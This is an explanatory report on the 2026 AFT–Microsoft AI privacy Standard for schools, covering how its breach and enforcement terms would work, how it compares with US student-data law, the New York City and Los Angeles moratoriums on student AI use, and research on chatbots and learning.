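1. The Academy alleges a breach, and the two sides discuss in good faith how to correct it.
2. Microsoft gets a "reasonable" time to cure it, depending on the complexity of the problem, the risk, and the time needed to make and check the repair.
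3. If they disagree about whether there was a breach, how long the cure should take or whether it is adequate, senior representatives must consult.
4. If a material or repeated breach remains unresolved, the Academy or the AFT may remove Microsoft from the Standard and pursue other legal remedies.
5. They may announce the removal publicly, normally after giving Microsoft at least five business days to comment on the draft.

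Only the last step specifies a number of days. An earlier clause allows Microsoft's removal after "the period set forth in Principle 5", but Principle 5 sets no period. If Microsoft has started a repair and is pursuing it diligently, the union can't remove the company merely because the repair is unfinished.

One can reasonably argue for flexibility, since closing a security hole may take a day and retraining a large model may take months. But the contract could have set a maximum repair time, or required Microsoft to withdraw a suspect model during the repair. As written, the procedure could let students keep using the passage generator all winter unless somebody obtained an injunction.

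It is also unclear what would cure a breach that involved training. Deleting the 40,000 copied prompts would leave their effect in the model's weights. Restoring the version from before March would remove that effect, and should be easy for a small model. For a large one, Microsoft might prefer to add a filter that blocks passages resembling student essays. The contract accepts corrective measures that give "substantially equivalent or greater protection". A filter shouldn't qualify, because the ban covers any use of the essays and a filter would only hide the result of that use.

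Removal would hurt Microsoft mainly through publicity. The company would have to stop presenting itself as a participant and post the removal on its trust page, together with the union's public statements. Because Microsoft sells to thousands of school systems, the publicity could cost it more than damages to one district. The announcement must be accurate, though, and can't present a disputed matter as settled, so if Microsoft denied an allegation, the union could describe it but not say it had been proved.

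Microsoft also promised to defend the Academy and the AFT if a district or a user sues them over harm arising directly from a covered product, and to pay the resulting damages or any settlement it approves. This lets the union back the Standard without taking on the risk of Microsoft's software. The promise applies only if Microsoft controls the defense. If Dana's family sued the AFT over the essay, Microsoft's lawyers would be defending the union while the union was accusing Microsoft. The lawyers would have good reason to argue that no training took place, even if the union believed it had. The Standard contains no similar promise to defend districts.

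### Parents, students and teachers

Dana's mother has the most obvious grievance but the weakest position, because she didn't sign either agreement and the enforcement clauses name only the Academy, the AFT and the school customer. American courts sometimes let an outsider sue under a contract made for her benefit. She could point out that Covered Data belongs partly to students and that the guiding principle is to protect them and their families. Microsoft would reply that the contract lists who may enforce it and leaves families out, which is probably the stronger argument.

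She can report the harm to Microsoft, complain to the school board and press the district to act. The Standard doesn't reduce any rights the law gives her.

Ms. Reyes isn't a party to the contract either, although it protects the assignments and comments she writes in the product. If she belongs to the AFT, she can take the streetlights passage to her union, which can start the Academy's procedure. A teacher in another union could send the Academy the same evidence, but that union would have no formal role in the procedure.

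Even a district can't enforce the terms on the family guide or the fairness study, though neither would help much with Dana's essay. The bigger practical problem is that the annual statement and the test results go to the Academy, so a district may have the right to enforce a term but lack the evidence to do so.

### If the district had never opted in

If the engineer had taken the same 40,000 prompts from a district that never asked for the Standard, the harm to Dana would be the same, but the legal position would be quite different.

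| Question | District that opted in | District that never opted in |
|---|---|---|
| Did the project break a contract? | Yes, because the ban covers every AI model | Unclear, because Microsoft's general terms ban training only "generative AI foundation" models |
| Is notice due within 72 hours? | Yes, if the misuse counts as a Breach | Not under the Standard, though other terms or the law may require notice |
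| What can the district enforce? | The Standard's terms and the rest of its agreement | Only its existing agreement and the law |
| Can the Academy act over its data? | Yes | Probably not |

The model in this example is generative but small, so Microsoft could argue that it isn't a foundation model. The district might answer that the engineer must have started from one. A court would then have to decide this technical question, even though it is irrelevant under the Standard.

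Microsoft has to follow the principles only for customers that opted in, but the definition of Covered Data includes no such limit. The annual statement must confirm that the company used "no Covered Data" for training. Read literally, that phrase covers data from every American school that licenses a covered product, so a false statement might give the Academy grounds to complain even about a district that never opted in. Microsoft would presumably argue that the opt-in rule limits the whole document. The Academy could avoid the dispute by asking for a statement that expressly covers all school customers.

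### If Microsoft leaves, or the contract ends

Microsoft may leave the Standard on 60 days' written notice without giving a reason. If the Academy accused Microsoft of a breach on 4 October and Microsoft gave notice on 8 October, its departure would take effect on 7 December, possibly before the senior representatives had finished their consultation. A company that the union removes must post a notice on the trust page, but a company that resigned first might avoid this duty.

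Resigning wouldn't undo a breach that had already happened, and the training ban continues permanently. Reporters would probably also notice a company that left days after an accusation. Still, the Academy could have required a company under investigation to stay until the procedure ended.

The contract also has two provisions on how long it lasts. Part I sets a two-year term, renewable in writing. Under Part II, the agreement continues "for the term specified in the applicable service agreement", which could end earlier or later. The two-year term is more specific to the principles and probably takes precedence between Microsoft and the Academy.

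Principles 9 and 10 also conflict on how long Microsoft must report breaches after the contract ends, and neither clearly covers a trained model. Microsoft could delete every copy of the 40,000 prompts and keep the passage generator. It would then say it no longer held Covered Data and owed no further notices, even though the generator might still reproduce parts of Dana's essay. A district could prevent this by extending the reporting duty to any model trained on its data.

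### "Legally enforceable" and "iron-clad"

The Standard is legally enforceable for the Academy and for districts that have put it in their agreements. K-12 Dive and Engadget both called it legally enforceable, but Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft Elevate was more exact when he told Keierleber that districts can enforce the standards if they adopt them. A parent who hears only "legally enforceable" might assume that she can enforce the Standard herself, or that her district already can.

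The training ban is tightly written, but the means of discovering a violation are much weaker, so Randi Weingarten's description, "iron-clad", is too strong. *Teachers union reaches AI privacy deal with Microsoft* (ByoViral, 2026) lists a September *Mother Jones* article on the deal whose headline includes "Compliance Remains an Open Question". That seems fair, because the contract's main assurance about training is a statement from Microsoft itself.

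Sparks reported that Smith responded to such doubts by saying the agreement had to "have teeth", including audits and legal enforcement. Weingarten also responded to these doubts, saying that anything less than legally enforceable provisions "is simply a wish list". She has a point, because unlike the Standard, the union's 2024 guardrails gave nobody a claim against Microsoft.

The contract may also be most useful for preventing breaches. Microsoft would gain little from the 40,000 prompts compared with what it would lose from a public removal and a lawsuit, so it has good reason to build its systems so that an engineer can't copy the prompts. Deliberate, company-wide training on school data therefore seems unlikely. A mistake or an unauthorized project is easier to imagine, and the Standard gives outsiders few ways to discover one.

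Dana's district illustrates why Fairplay wants regulators to handle enforcement. The district has a claim only because Ms. Reyes remembered the streetlights, and it would need a lawyer and a machine-learning expert to pursue that claim.

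## What US law already required, and whether legislators should act instead

When the AFT announced the Standard, several laws already limited what a supplier could do with student data, and parts of the Standard repeat them. Dana's district therefore had more than its contract to rely on when the engineer copied her essay. The union said it was acting in the absence of "any meaningful federal and state rules governing artificial intelligence in ...", a claim that is more accurate about chatbot behavior than about student data.

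### FERPA: the school's duty

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which Congress passed in 1974, applies to schools that take federal education money, including almost every public school. It protects "education records", which are records that directly relate to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose them. Parents can also inspect the records and ask for corrections, and these rights pass to the student at 18.

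Schools rarely ask for consent before they give software companies student data. They use an exception for "school officials", which can include an outside supplier if it does work the school would otherwise give its own staff. The school must keep direct control over how the supplier uses and maintains the records, and the supplier may use them only for the purpose for which it received them. A supplier that receives Dana's essay to comment on it therefore can't use it to train a model for other customers.

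A district can exercise control over an AI supplier through contract terms and settings. The privacy site Stealth Cloud therefore overstates the problem when it calls a district's "direct control" "largely fictional" because the district doesn't run the supplier's servers or training. But the district does need effective terms, and the Standard would help with that.

FERPA has two gaps that matter for AI. Schools and suppliers may generally use records after removing whatever could reasonably identify a student, so a properly anonymized essay could go into training data. The law also covers only records that are "maintained", and a chat that disappears at the end of a session may not qualify. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that papers students grade for each other are not yet education records, partly because the school isn't maintaining them at that stage. A stored chat is much more clearly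 covered, so Dana's mother could ask to see it, and the district would have 45 days to show her. The Standard does not give the parent of a 14-year-old this right.

Schools are mainly responsible for complying with FERPA. Sparks reported that in August 2026 Anthropic warned teachers that uploading student work without district approval might violate it. Anthropic had promised not to train on the work, but that promise doesn't authorize the disclosure.

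Parents cannot sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), but they can complain to the Student Privacy Policy Office in the US Department of Education. The department can withhold federal money from a school, a drastic penalty it has historically avoided. If a supplier improperly passes records on, the department can bar the school from giving that supplier access to records for at least five years.

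### COPPA: the company's duty

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13, so it doesn't apply to Dana. But suppose her nine-year-old brother reads aloud to a tool that records his voice. COPPA requires the "operator" of an online service for children to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting such data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes and enforces the detailed rules, has long let schools consent in place of parents. K-12 Dive reports that schools may still do this if the company uses the data only for education, not commercially. A district could therefore approve the reading tool for a whole third grade, but that wouldn't let the supplier use the recordings to build a product for call centers.

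The rule changed recently. The Federal Trade Commission's amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. They were the first major update since 2013, according to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025). The main changes are:

- Companies need separate opt-in consent from parents before they use children's data for targeted advertising or disclose it to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosure to train AI is not integral.
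- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints.
- Companies need a written security program and a written retention policy, and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

The FTC had proposed writing the school-consent exception into the COPPA rule, which might have been the change schools noticed most. It left the exception out because the Education Department was expected to amend its FERPA regulations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. The privacy group PIPC, in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, called the FTC's reason "a flimsy excuse" that left schools and parents uncertain. PIPC has a point, because a district that approves software for thousands of young children would rather rely on a rule than on guidance.

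Parents can't sue under COPPA either. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. FTC officials have said they will keep bringing children's privacy cases, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But families can sometimes sue over the same conduct under state law. A federal appeals court allowed such claims in *Jones v. Google*, a case about tracking children on YouTube.

### Who asks the parents

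Under the Standard, who must get consent for children under 13 depends on whether Microsoft is a controller or a processor. In an addendum to its contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction, Microsoft describes itself as a "school-authorized service provider" and makes the school responsible for any required notice and consent.

Microsoft must provide a way to record who has consented, but the district usually has to obtain the consent. If an elementary school has 600 children under 13 and 480 families return the form, somebody at the school has to chase the other 120 families, disable the tool for their children, or decide that the district can lawfully consent on their behalf.

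COPPA places the duty on the operator, and a private contract can't override that. The law doesn't use the words "processor" and "controller". In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of unlawfully outsourcing its COPPA duties to schools while using children's data for advertising. Microsoft is in a better position, since the Standard bans advertising and the FTC accepts school consent for purely educational use. But this clause may not settle who would answer to the FTC. It also conflicts with Principle 5, as does the clause on memory features.

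### New York and California

The AFT's claim looks weakest when set against state law, and New York is an awkward example for the union because the Academy has its headquarters there. New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, prohibits suppliers from selling student data or using it for commercial or marketing purposes. The state's regulations define those purposes to include using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". On a plain reading, a company that trained its school chatbot on identifiable essays by New York students would already be breaking the law.

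The same law requires a supplier to report a breach to the district within seven calendar days. The district must then inform the state's chief privacy officer within 10 days and affected families within 60. The Standard sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it only requires Microsoft to notify the district. The state can fine suppliers and cut off their access to student data. A parent can file a complaint, though the law creates no right to sue the district.

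California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2016, bars school technology companies from selling student information, using it to target advertising or building profiles for purposes unrelated to school. It also requires them to delete data when a school asks. But the act expressly allows a company to use the information to develop and improve its own service, which could include training AI models. The Standard would therefore add much more for a district in California than for one in New York. The California act also excludes general-audience services, so it has roughly the same gap as the Standard for products like ordinary Copilot Chat.

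A separate California law requires the contracts to state that student records remain the district's property, to prohibit targeted advertising and to explain how the supplier will report a breach.

These laws have led to penalties, but slowly. In November 2025 the attorneys general of New York, California and Connecticut announced a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach that exposed millions of students' data about four years earlier.

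A few rules were specifically about AI in schools. Tennessee and Ohio require districts to adopt AI policies but leave much of the content to the districts. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to software and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also lets injured users sue. Neither state's law bans companion chatbots from schools.

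Weingarten's narrower statement in the AFT press release is easier to defend. She said that FERPA and HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, "never envisioned the advent of AI". That is true of FERPA, which dates from 1974, but it still protects a student's essay whether a clerk or a chatbot handles it. It has no rules on automated grading, agentic features or software that imitates a friend.

### The agreement many districts already sign

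Before the Standard, districts also had a contract they could copy. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts, states and suppliers, publishes a National Data Privacy Agreement for use with school technology companies. The 2020 version allows suppliers to use student data only to provide the service and bans using it for targeted advertising. Suppliers must dispose of the data within 60 days of a district's written request, compared with 180 days under the Standard. They must report a data breach within 72 hours of confirming it, whereas the Standard's 72 hours start earlier, once Microsoft reasonably suspects a breach.

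The agreement includes a short form that lets a supplier offer the same terms to other districts in the state. Once one district's lawyer has negotiated with a supplier, a neighboring district can sign the form and get the same protections. Microsoft has not published anything as simple for the Standard.

The older agreement is much weaker on AI training, however, because it lets suppliers use de-identified data for research and development of their educational products. The Standard closes most of that gap. A district that already has the older agreement with Microsoft could add the Standard's training ban and keep the 60-day deadline, because the Standard doesn't weaken stronger terms.

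### The Standard beside the law

The table compares the contract with federal law and the two states' laws. "New" means that those laws had no equivalent duty.

| Matter | Law before the Standard | The Standard | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | FERPA restricts use of identifiable records; New York bars using them to improve products, while California lets suppliers improve their own service | No training on Covered Data, even de-identified, except for safety | Partly repeats New York law; the ban on de-identified data is new |
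| Advertising | COPPA requires a parent's consent for targeted ads to under-13s; New York and California ban targeted ads based on student data | No advertising use at all | Mostly repeats the law |
| Breach notice | None in FERPA or COPPA; seven days in New York | 72 hours, to the district | New in most states; faster in New York |
| Deletion | COPPA bars indefinite retention; California requires deletion when a school asks | 180 days, with a separate limit for backups | Adds a deadline to an existing duty |
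| Companion chatbots | Disclosure and crisis procedures in California and New York | Banned in covered products | New |
| Consent for under-13s | The company's duty, though a school may consent for educational use | The district's task when Microsoft is a processor | Shifts work to the district |
| Who can enforce | Federal and state agencies | The Academy, the AFT and districts that opted in | New enforcers, but still no parents |

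The Standard also bars Microsoft from training on teachers' lesson plans, such as Ms. Reyes's, a protection the table leaves out. FERPA protects students' records, and New York's law covers some teacher evaluation data, but neither protects an ordinary lesson plan.

### Contract or statute

According to Fortune (2026), Weingarten called the agreement "a very important first step" but said, "I want to have safeguards in law." She also told reporters that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state rules.

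Microsoft has been less explicit. Its fact sheet presents the Standard as a set of clear guidelines and doesn't mention legislation. In July 2026, the software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for federal legislation to create a single national AI standard. A strong standard could help districts, but a national standard can also stop states from going further. A weak one that overrode New York's student-data law would leave families there worse off.

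Josh Golin of Fairplay thinks the unions should never have been in this position. In Fairplay's statement, he argued that Congress and the states should already have created industry-wide standards, enforceable by attorneys general and through private lawsuits. He said students will use AI products at home, probably without any protections. He also worried that the deal would "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking schools don't need legislation.

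Broader coverage is a strong argument for a statute. A law could bind Google on the same day as Microsoft, protect students in districts that never asked for protection, and prevent companies from withdrawing with 60 days' notice. It could also give Dana's mother her own right to sue, which FERPA, COPPA and the Standard do not.

But passing a law doesn't guarantee enforcement. FERPA has been in force for half a century, and a parent with a good case still depends on a federal office to pursue it. This supports Golin's call for a law that allows private lawsuits. A class action could ruin a small supplier over a minor mistake, but a legislature could limit damages or allow time to correct a first violation.

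Contracts can also change faster than the law. The Standard comes up for renewal after two years, while twelve years passed between major updates to the COPPA rule. But Microsoft must agree to every improvement. A legislature can require an inspection of training datasets, which a union can only request.

From the school-choice side, EFI's *AFT and Microsoft Reach AI Privacy Agreement for Schools* warns that the deal may shape privacy policy for AI in public schools and could affect parental oversight. No district has to accept the Standard, but nobody elected the AFT to write privacy terms for the whole country. Parents also had no formal part in the contract, whereas a bill would at least get a public vote.

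It is hard to say whether the contract will delay legislation. It could make lawmakers complacent, as Golin fears, or it could show them that a large supplier can accept a ban on training with de-identified student data. The second seems at least as likely to me, mainly because the union is still lobbying.

### State purchasing rules

The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes that states set the conditions on which schools buy AI, an option between passing a broad AI law and leaving every district to negotiate by itself. It argues that thousands of districts now negotiate separately with sophisticated companies, often without the expertise to judge claims about accuracy, bias or security. A state could write the contract clauses once for all its districts and would have more bargaining power.

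The proposed clauses overlap with the Standard but differ in useful ways:

- Suppliers could not use student data for model training or resale without parental consent. The Standard is stricter, because no consent can lift its training ban.
- Districts or states would have a right to an independent audit, which would help with the engineer's hidden project. The Standard mostly offers reports and logs, and offers them to the Academy.
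- Before using a high-risk system, such as one that influences discipline, grading or special-education placement, a district would have to publish an assessment of its accuracy, its effects on different groups and how families can appeal. The Standard leaves most of this to teacher training.
- States would prohibit or strictly limit software that predicts which students will misbehave.

The memo gives two examples of what can go wrong. The Los Angeles school district hired a startup that misused student data, and an AI security camera at a school in Baltimore County mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The Standard might have helped with the data misuse if the startup had signed something similar. It wouldn't have covered the camera, which wasn't a generative AI product.

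Purchasing rules would still create paperwork for districts, and small districts might struggle to produce a serious assessment. The memo proposes state templates and technical help to address this, which would cost money. But the same terms would apply to every supplier that wanted to sell to schools in the state, without districts having to opt in.

### Where legislation stands

Congress had not filled the gap in the law when the agreement was announced. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reported in September 2026 that bipartisan AI legislation had failed to pass and that President Trump had joined the industry in trying to block state rules. The bills it named had little to do with classrooms. One would pause construction of AI data centers, and another would ban artificial superintelligence.

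Two other bills come closer, but they deal with children's use of technology generally and would not set terms for school AI contracts like those in the Standard. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. COPPA 2.0 would extend online privacy protections to teenagers, which would matter to Dana at 14.

The states have gone further, but have met resistance. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion chatbot law. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots from minors, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of them. Microsoft has accepted a restriction in its school products that Newsom declined to impose on the wider market.

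In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and requesting a federal proposal to override them. Under the order, the proposal should not override state laws on child safety or on state governments' own purchases of AI. School purchasing rules therefore appear relatively safe, though the order doesn't bind Congress.

Public opinion favors regulation. Gardenswartz's *Poll* (2026) reported in August that a growing majority of US voters worry about what AI does to learning. Some lawmakers are also trying to use existing law. Democrats asked federal agencies in December to investigate how Google promotes AI to schools, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

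## New York City and Los Angeles: whether students should use AI at all

A school district can keep chatbots away from its students without a new law or a supplier's agreement. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US districts, both announced limits on 2 September 2026, a week before the AFT and Microsoft presented the Standard. New York stopped student use of generative AI through eighth grade and kept limited use in high school. Los Angeles blocked it for all students.

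### New York City's moratorium

For the 2026–27 school year, the moratorium bars schools from using software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) reports that this affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment. The city also prohibits companion chatbots in all grades.

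New York City Public Schools' official policy, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, applies the moratorium only through eighth grade and allows "limited, guided use" in grades 9 to 12. High school students may use approved AI tools in career courses, under a teacher's supervision, and in five pilot programs. They must also all take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses in school. Other reports conflict on whether the ban covers high schools. Sparks described a one-year ban in "elementary, middle, and most high schools", and Gioino referred simply to a moratorium on AI in public schools.

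Still, the pilots can take at most 50,000 high school students. If 600,000 students are two-thirds of the total, about 300,000 are in high school, so the pilots leave out about five in six of them. Although "most high schools" misstates the rule, it roughly describes the rule's effect.

| Pilot tool | What students do with it | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence in English class | 15 minutes a week |
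| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher chose | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Work on set assignments and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Build an AI project about a community problem | One class period a week |

Microsoft makes none of these tools. Each high school may run pilots in up to five classes, a trained educator must supervise, and a student may take part in only one. If Dana were a ninth-grader in New York, she might get feedback on her essay from Quill for 15 minutes a week, as long as her school had applied and her English class was one of the five.

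The policy exempts assistive technology that a student's disability plan calls for, which the district is legally required to provide. English learners and students with disabilities also keep other tools they need. Under separate screen limits, students through second grade get no individual screen time in class, and the district recommends daily caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

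Teachers may keep using AI to plan lessons and handle routine tasks, as long as the tool has passed the district's privacy and security review. They may not use it to grade, monitor behavior, or make decisions about placement, promotion or graduation. This is stricter than the Standard, which lets Microsoft offer a grading tool if a teacher can review the result. In New York, Ms. Reyes could not use such a tool on her 150 essays even if she read every one.

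The main difficulty with New York City's ban is finding all the AI that schools use. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs already used in schools but would not name them. The officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, and they had not explained how they would enforce the rules. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, later listed the reading program Amira and products from the publisher HMH among those affected, and added that the district blocks ChatGPT and Claude in every grade.

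The Technology in Schools Coalition, a new group of educators, students, parents, officials and outside experts, will advise the district on what to do next. Its report is due in April 2027.

### Los Angeles's block

The restriction in Los Angeles is broader and much less formal. It became public at the first meeting of a school board committee on generative AI, held on the morning of 2 September (Los Angeles Unified School District [LAUSD], *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee*, 2026). *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators had imposed the block on their own authority. They considered it consistent with the board's June vote to limit screen time, although that vote had set no limits on AI.

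The block surprised board members too. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought that last year's policy still applied. Neither she nor her colleague Nick Melvoin objected to the block, but Melvoin was uneasy that the board had never authorized it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to thank the district instead.

The block affects an estimated 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. A web filter called Lightspeed stops district Chromebooks from opening any site or app that it categorizes as an AI tool, and tablets have a similar restriction. Until this year, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking a course on digital citizenship. Teachers still have access.

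LAUSD confirmed the change in an email to K-12 Dive but doesn't appear to have published a policy or a list of exceptions like New York's. Families who want to know whether a particular translation or reading aid is allowed therefore have to ask.

The filter doesn't apply to a student's own phone or laptop unless she signs in with her district account. It also blocks sites by category, so it can miss an AI feature inside an ordinary website, such as the summaries in Google's search results, which the district turned off separately.

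Gonez doesn't expect the pause to be permanent. Her committee meets next on 9 December and then three more times through April, and it must give the board its recommendations by the end of the school year.

Both districts have restricted AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed shortly afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" the chatbot, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. A ban was simpler then because it covered one website. Now AI is also built into reading programs, search engines and office software that schools bought for other reasons.

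### The parents' campaign

Kelly Clancy began objecting to AI in schools when her son, then in fourth grade, told her his class was replacing physical books with AI-based reading assessments. In 2025 she and other New York parents began demanding a moratorium, Keierleber reported. Clancy founded the group Parents for A.I. Caution.

New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first AI guidance in March. According to Hidalgo, the guidance restricted nothing and gave the parents something specific to oppose. In April, more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools. By June, AIM, a coalition formed to seek a moratorium, had met with the chancellor, and his spokesperson had told News 12 New York that the previous administration "hit the gas on AI without genuine family engagement". A majority of the City Council endorsed a pause before the mayor announced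 one.

In Los Angeles, the pressure came from Schools Beyond Screens, a group of parents and teachers that had already won the screen-time limits. The campaign has since reached Chicago, where school board candidates were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The federal government has mostly stayed out of the debate. In an August letter, the US Department of Education warned against confusing school technology with consumer technology but accepted that device limits are a local decision.

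Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Education Week (2026) that there is a good argument for turning off the most problematic student-facing features. But she would rather have schools or communities decide than set one rule for a district the size of New York or Los Angeles.

Clancy told the same publication that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Microsoft and the AFT announced the Standard a week after the two cities acted, but they had been bargaining for months, so the timing does not prove Clancy's point. The wider campaign may well have helped, though. Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber that the Standard was a chance to address some of AI skeptics' concerns.

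### A contract that fits with a ban or without one

The Standard neither bans classroom use of AI nor requires it. A district can turn off covered products by grade, so New York could sign the Standard and still block all of them for students through eighth grade.

Signing would still be of some use. Suppose Dana goes to school in Los Angeles and can't open a chatbot on her school laptop. Her teacher can, and might paste Dana's essay into a lesson-planning tool to prepare a class on endings. The essay would then reach Microsoft. If the tool is a covered product and the district has adopted the Standard, the training ban applies to the essay just as if Dana had typed it in.

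Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's teachers' union, can therefore back both the contract and the moratorium without contradiction. He told Gioino that the union does not think AI use is appropriate from kindergarten through eighth grade "at this point in time". He wants teachers already trained in AI to review the products before the city considers lifting the moratorium, and to decide what suits each grade. In her May plan, Weingarten had asked for less on this point, a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

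Fairplay's Josh Golin objects that the deal "elides the most important question of all": whether schools should use student-facing AI. His organization wants a five-year pause on all generative AI products in schools. According to Common Dreams, he also sees "no evidence" that such products teach children well, and growing signs that they hinder learning.

The contract deliberately leaves out whether students should use AI at all. A supplier could hardly promise a union that fourth-graders in Ohio won't use chatbots when their school board makes that decision. But the Academy could have asked for a commitment on learning, such as a duty to test whether a product teaches anything before selling it to schools. The study that Microsoft must fund is about fairness and accessibility, and a product could pass every test in the contract while its users learned less than they would from a textbook.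 Clancy's description of the Standard as "a giant nothingburger" is unfair to its privacy terms but close to right about learning.

Spelhaug warns against casual, unsupervised use of AI. He also told Keierleber that AI can be "a pretty valuable tool" when students use it to explore their learning materials and put them in context. Researchers have tested versions of both claims.

### What happens when students use a chatbot to study

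In March 2026 a Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, identified 20 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. Students often performed better while they had access to AI, but the gains could shrink or disappear when they were tested without it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 more studies to the review in November. Most of the 52 are randomized trials, in which access to AI is assigned at random, so differences in results shouldn't merely reflect which students were keen to use it.

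Their main conclusion is similar to Spelhaug's but less optimistic. AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them, but neither use helps consistently.

Researchers at Cambridge and Microsoft ran one of the most relevant experiments (Kreijkes et al., 2026). They had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages of text. Depending on the condition, the students used a chatbot, took notes, or did both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, did significantly better on comprehension and retention than those who used only the chatbot. The students nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

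Walker and colleagues report the direction of that result but not its size. The study also covered only two passages, and its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A newer model would explain the passages better, but that probably wouldn't close the gap if students benefit from notes because they have to choose what matters and put it in their own words. A better chatbot leaves them even less of that to do.

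In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high school students took part in four 90-minute math sessions over a semester. Some practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that would simply give the answer. Others used a tutoring version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised students' grades during practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than they otherwise would have, so a student who would have scored 70 would get about 58. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

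This trial is the best evidence for Spelhaug's warning about casual use. It is also a reason to be careful with his other claim, because preventing most of the damage falls short of improving learning. The trial covered one subject in one country, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes in math, so they are less likely to mislead students, but this also makes copying their answers more tempting.

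A much larger study suggests that something similar happens outside experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online math program, by American students from fifth grade to college. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on unsupervised word problems. On supervised word problems, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 80% right, that would mean getting 75% right (odds of three to one instead of four to one). The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot, so the link is an inference, though a fairly convincing one.

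In a trial with a newer model, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 199 US college students work through tasks with feedback from GPT-5. Students who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. The participants were adults recruited online, and they may have read the explanations more carefully than a tired 15-year-old would. Still, the result suggests that a tutor mode is not necessarily better for making students wait for the answer. None of the review's summaries mentions a test of Study and Learn, Microsoft's version of such a mode.

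### The best school trials of 2026

In the most encouraging large trial, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) followed 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone for eight weeks. Teachers in the AI group used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their math lessons. Students worked in pairs on objectives the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Math scores in the AI group rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, a gain that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

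That is a good result for eight weeks. But Google was testing its own product. The trial also compared normal lessons with a package that included pair work and discussion, so some of the gain may have come from those rather than the product. Students who were already stronger in math gained more. It is hard to know how far the result carries over to a school in Queens.

The largest American trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, who practiced math on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. Students with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. When the platform required three correct answers in a row before students could move on, the AI group did better on one item they had practiced, but not on the broader measure.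 The review's summary doesn't identify the model behind the tutor.

In Taiwan, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 high school students the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month Python programming course. For one group, software chose each student's next problem based on signs of how they were learning. The other group worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. The adaptive order raised scores on an unaided certification exam by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile, and beginners benefited most. Because every student had the AI tutor, the trial can't show whether having one was better than having none.

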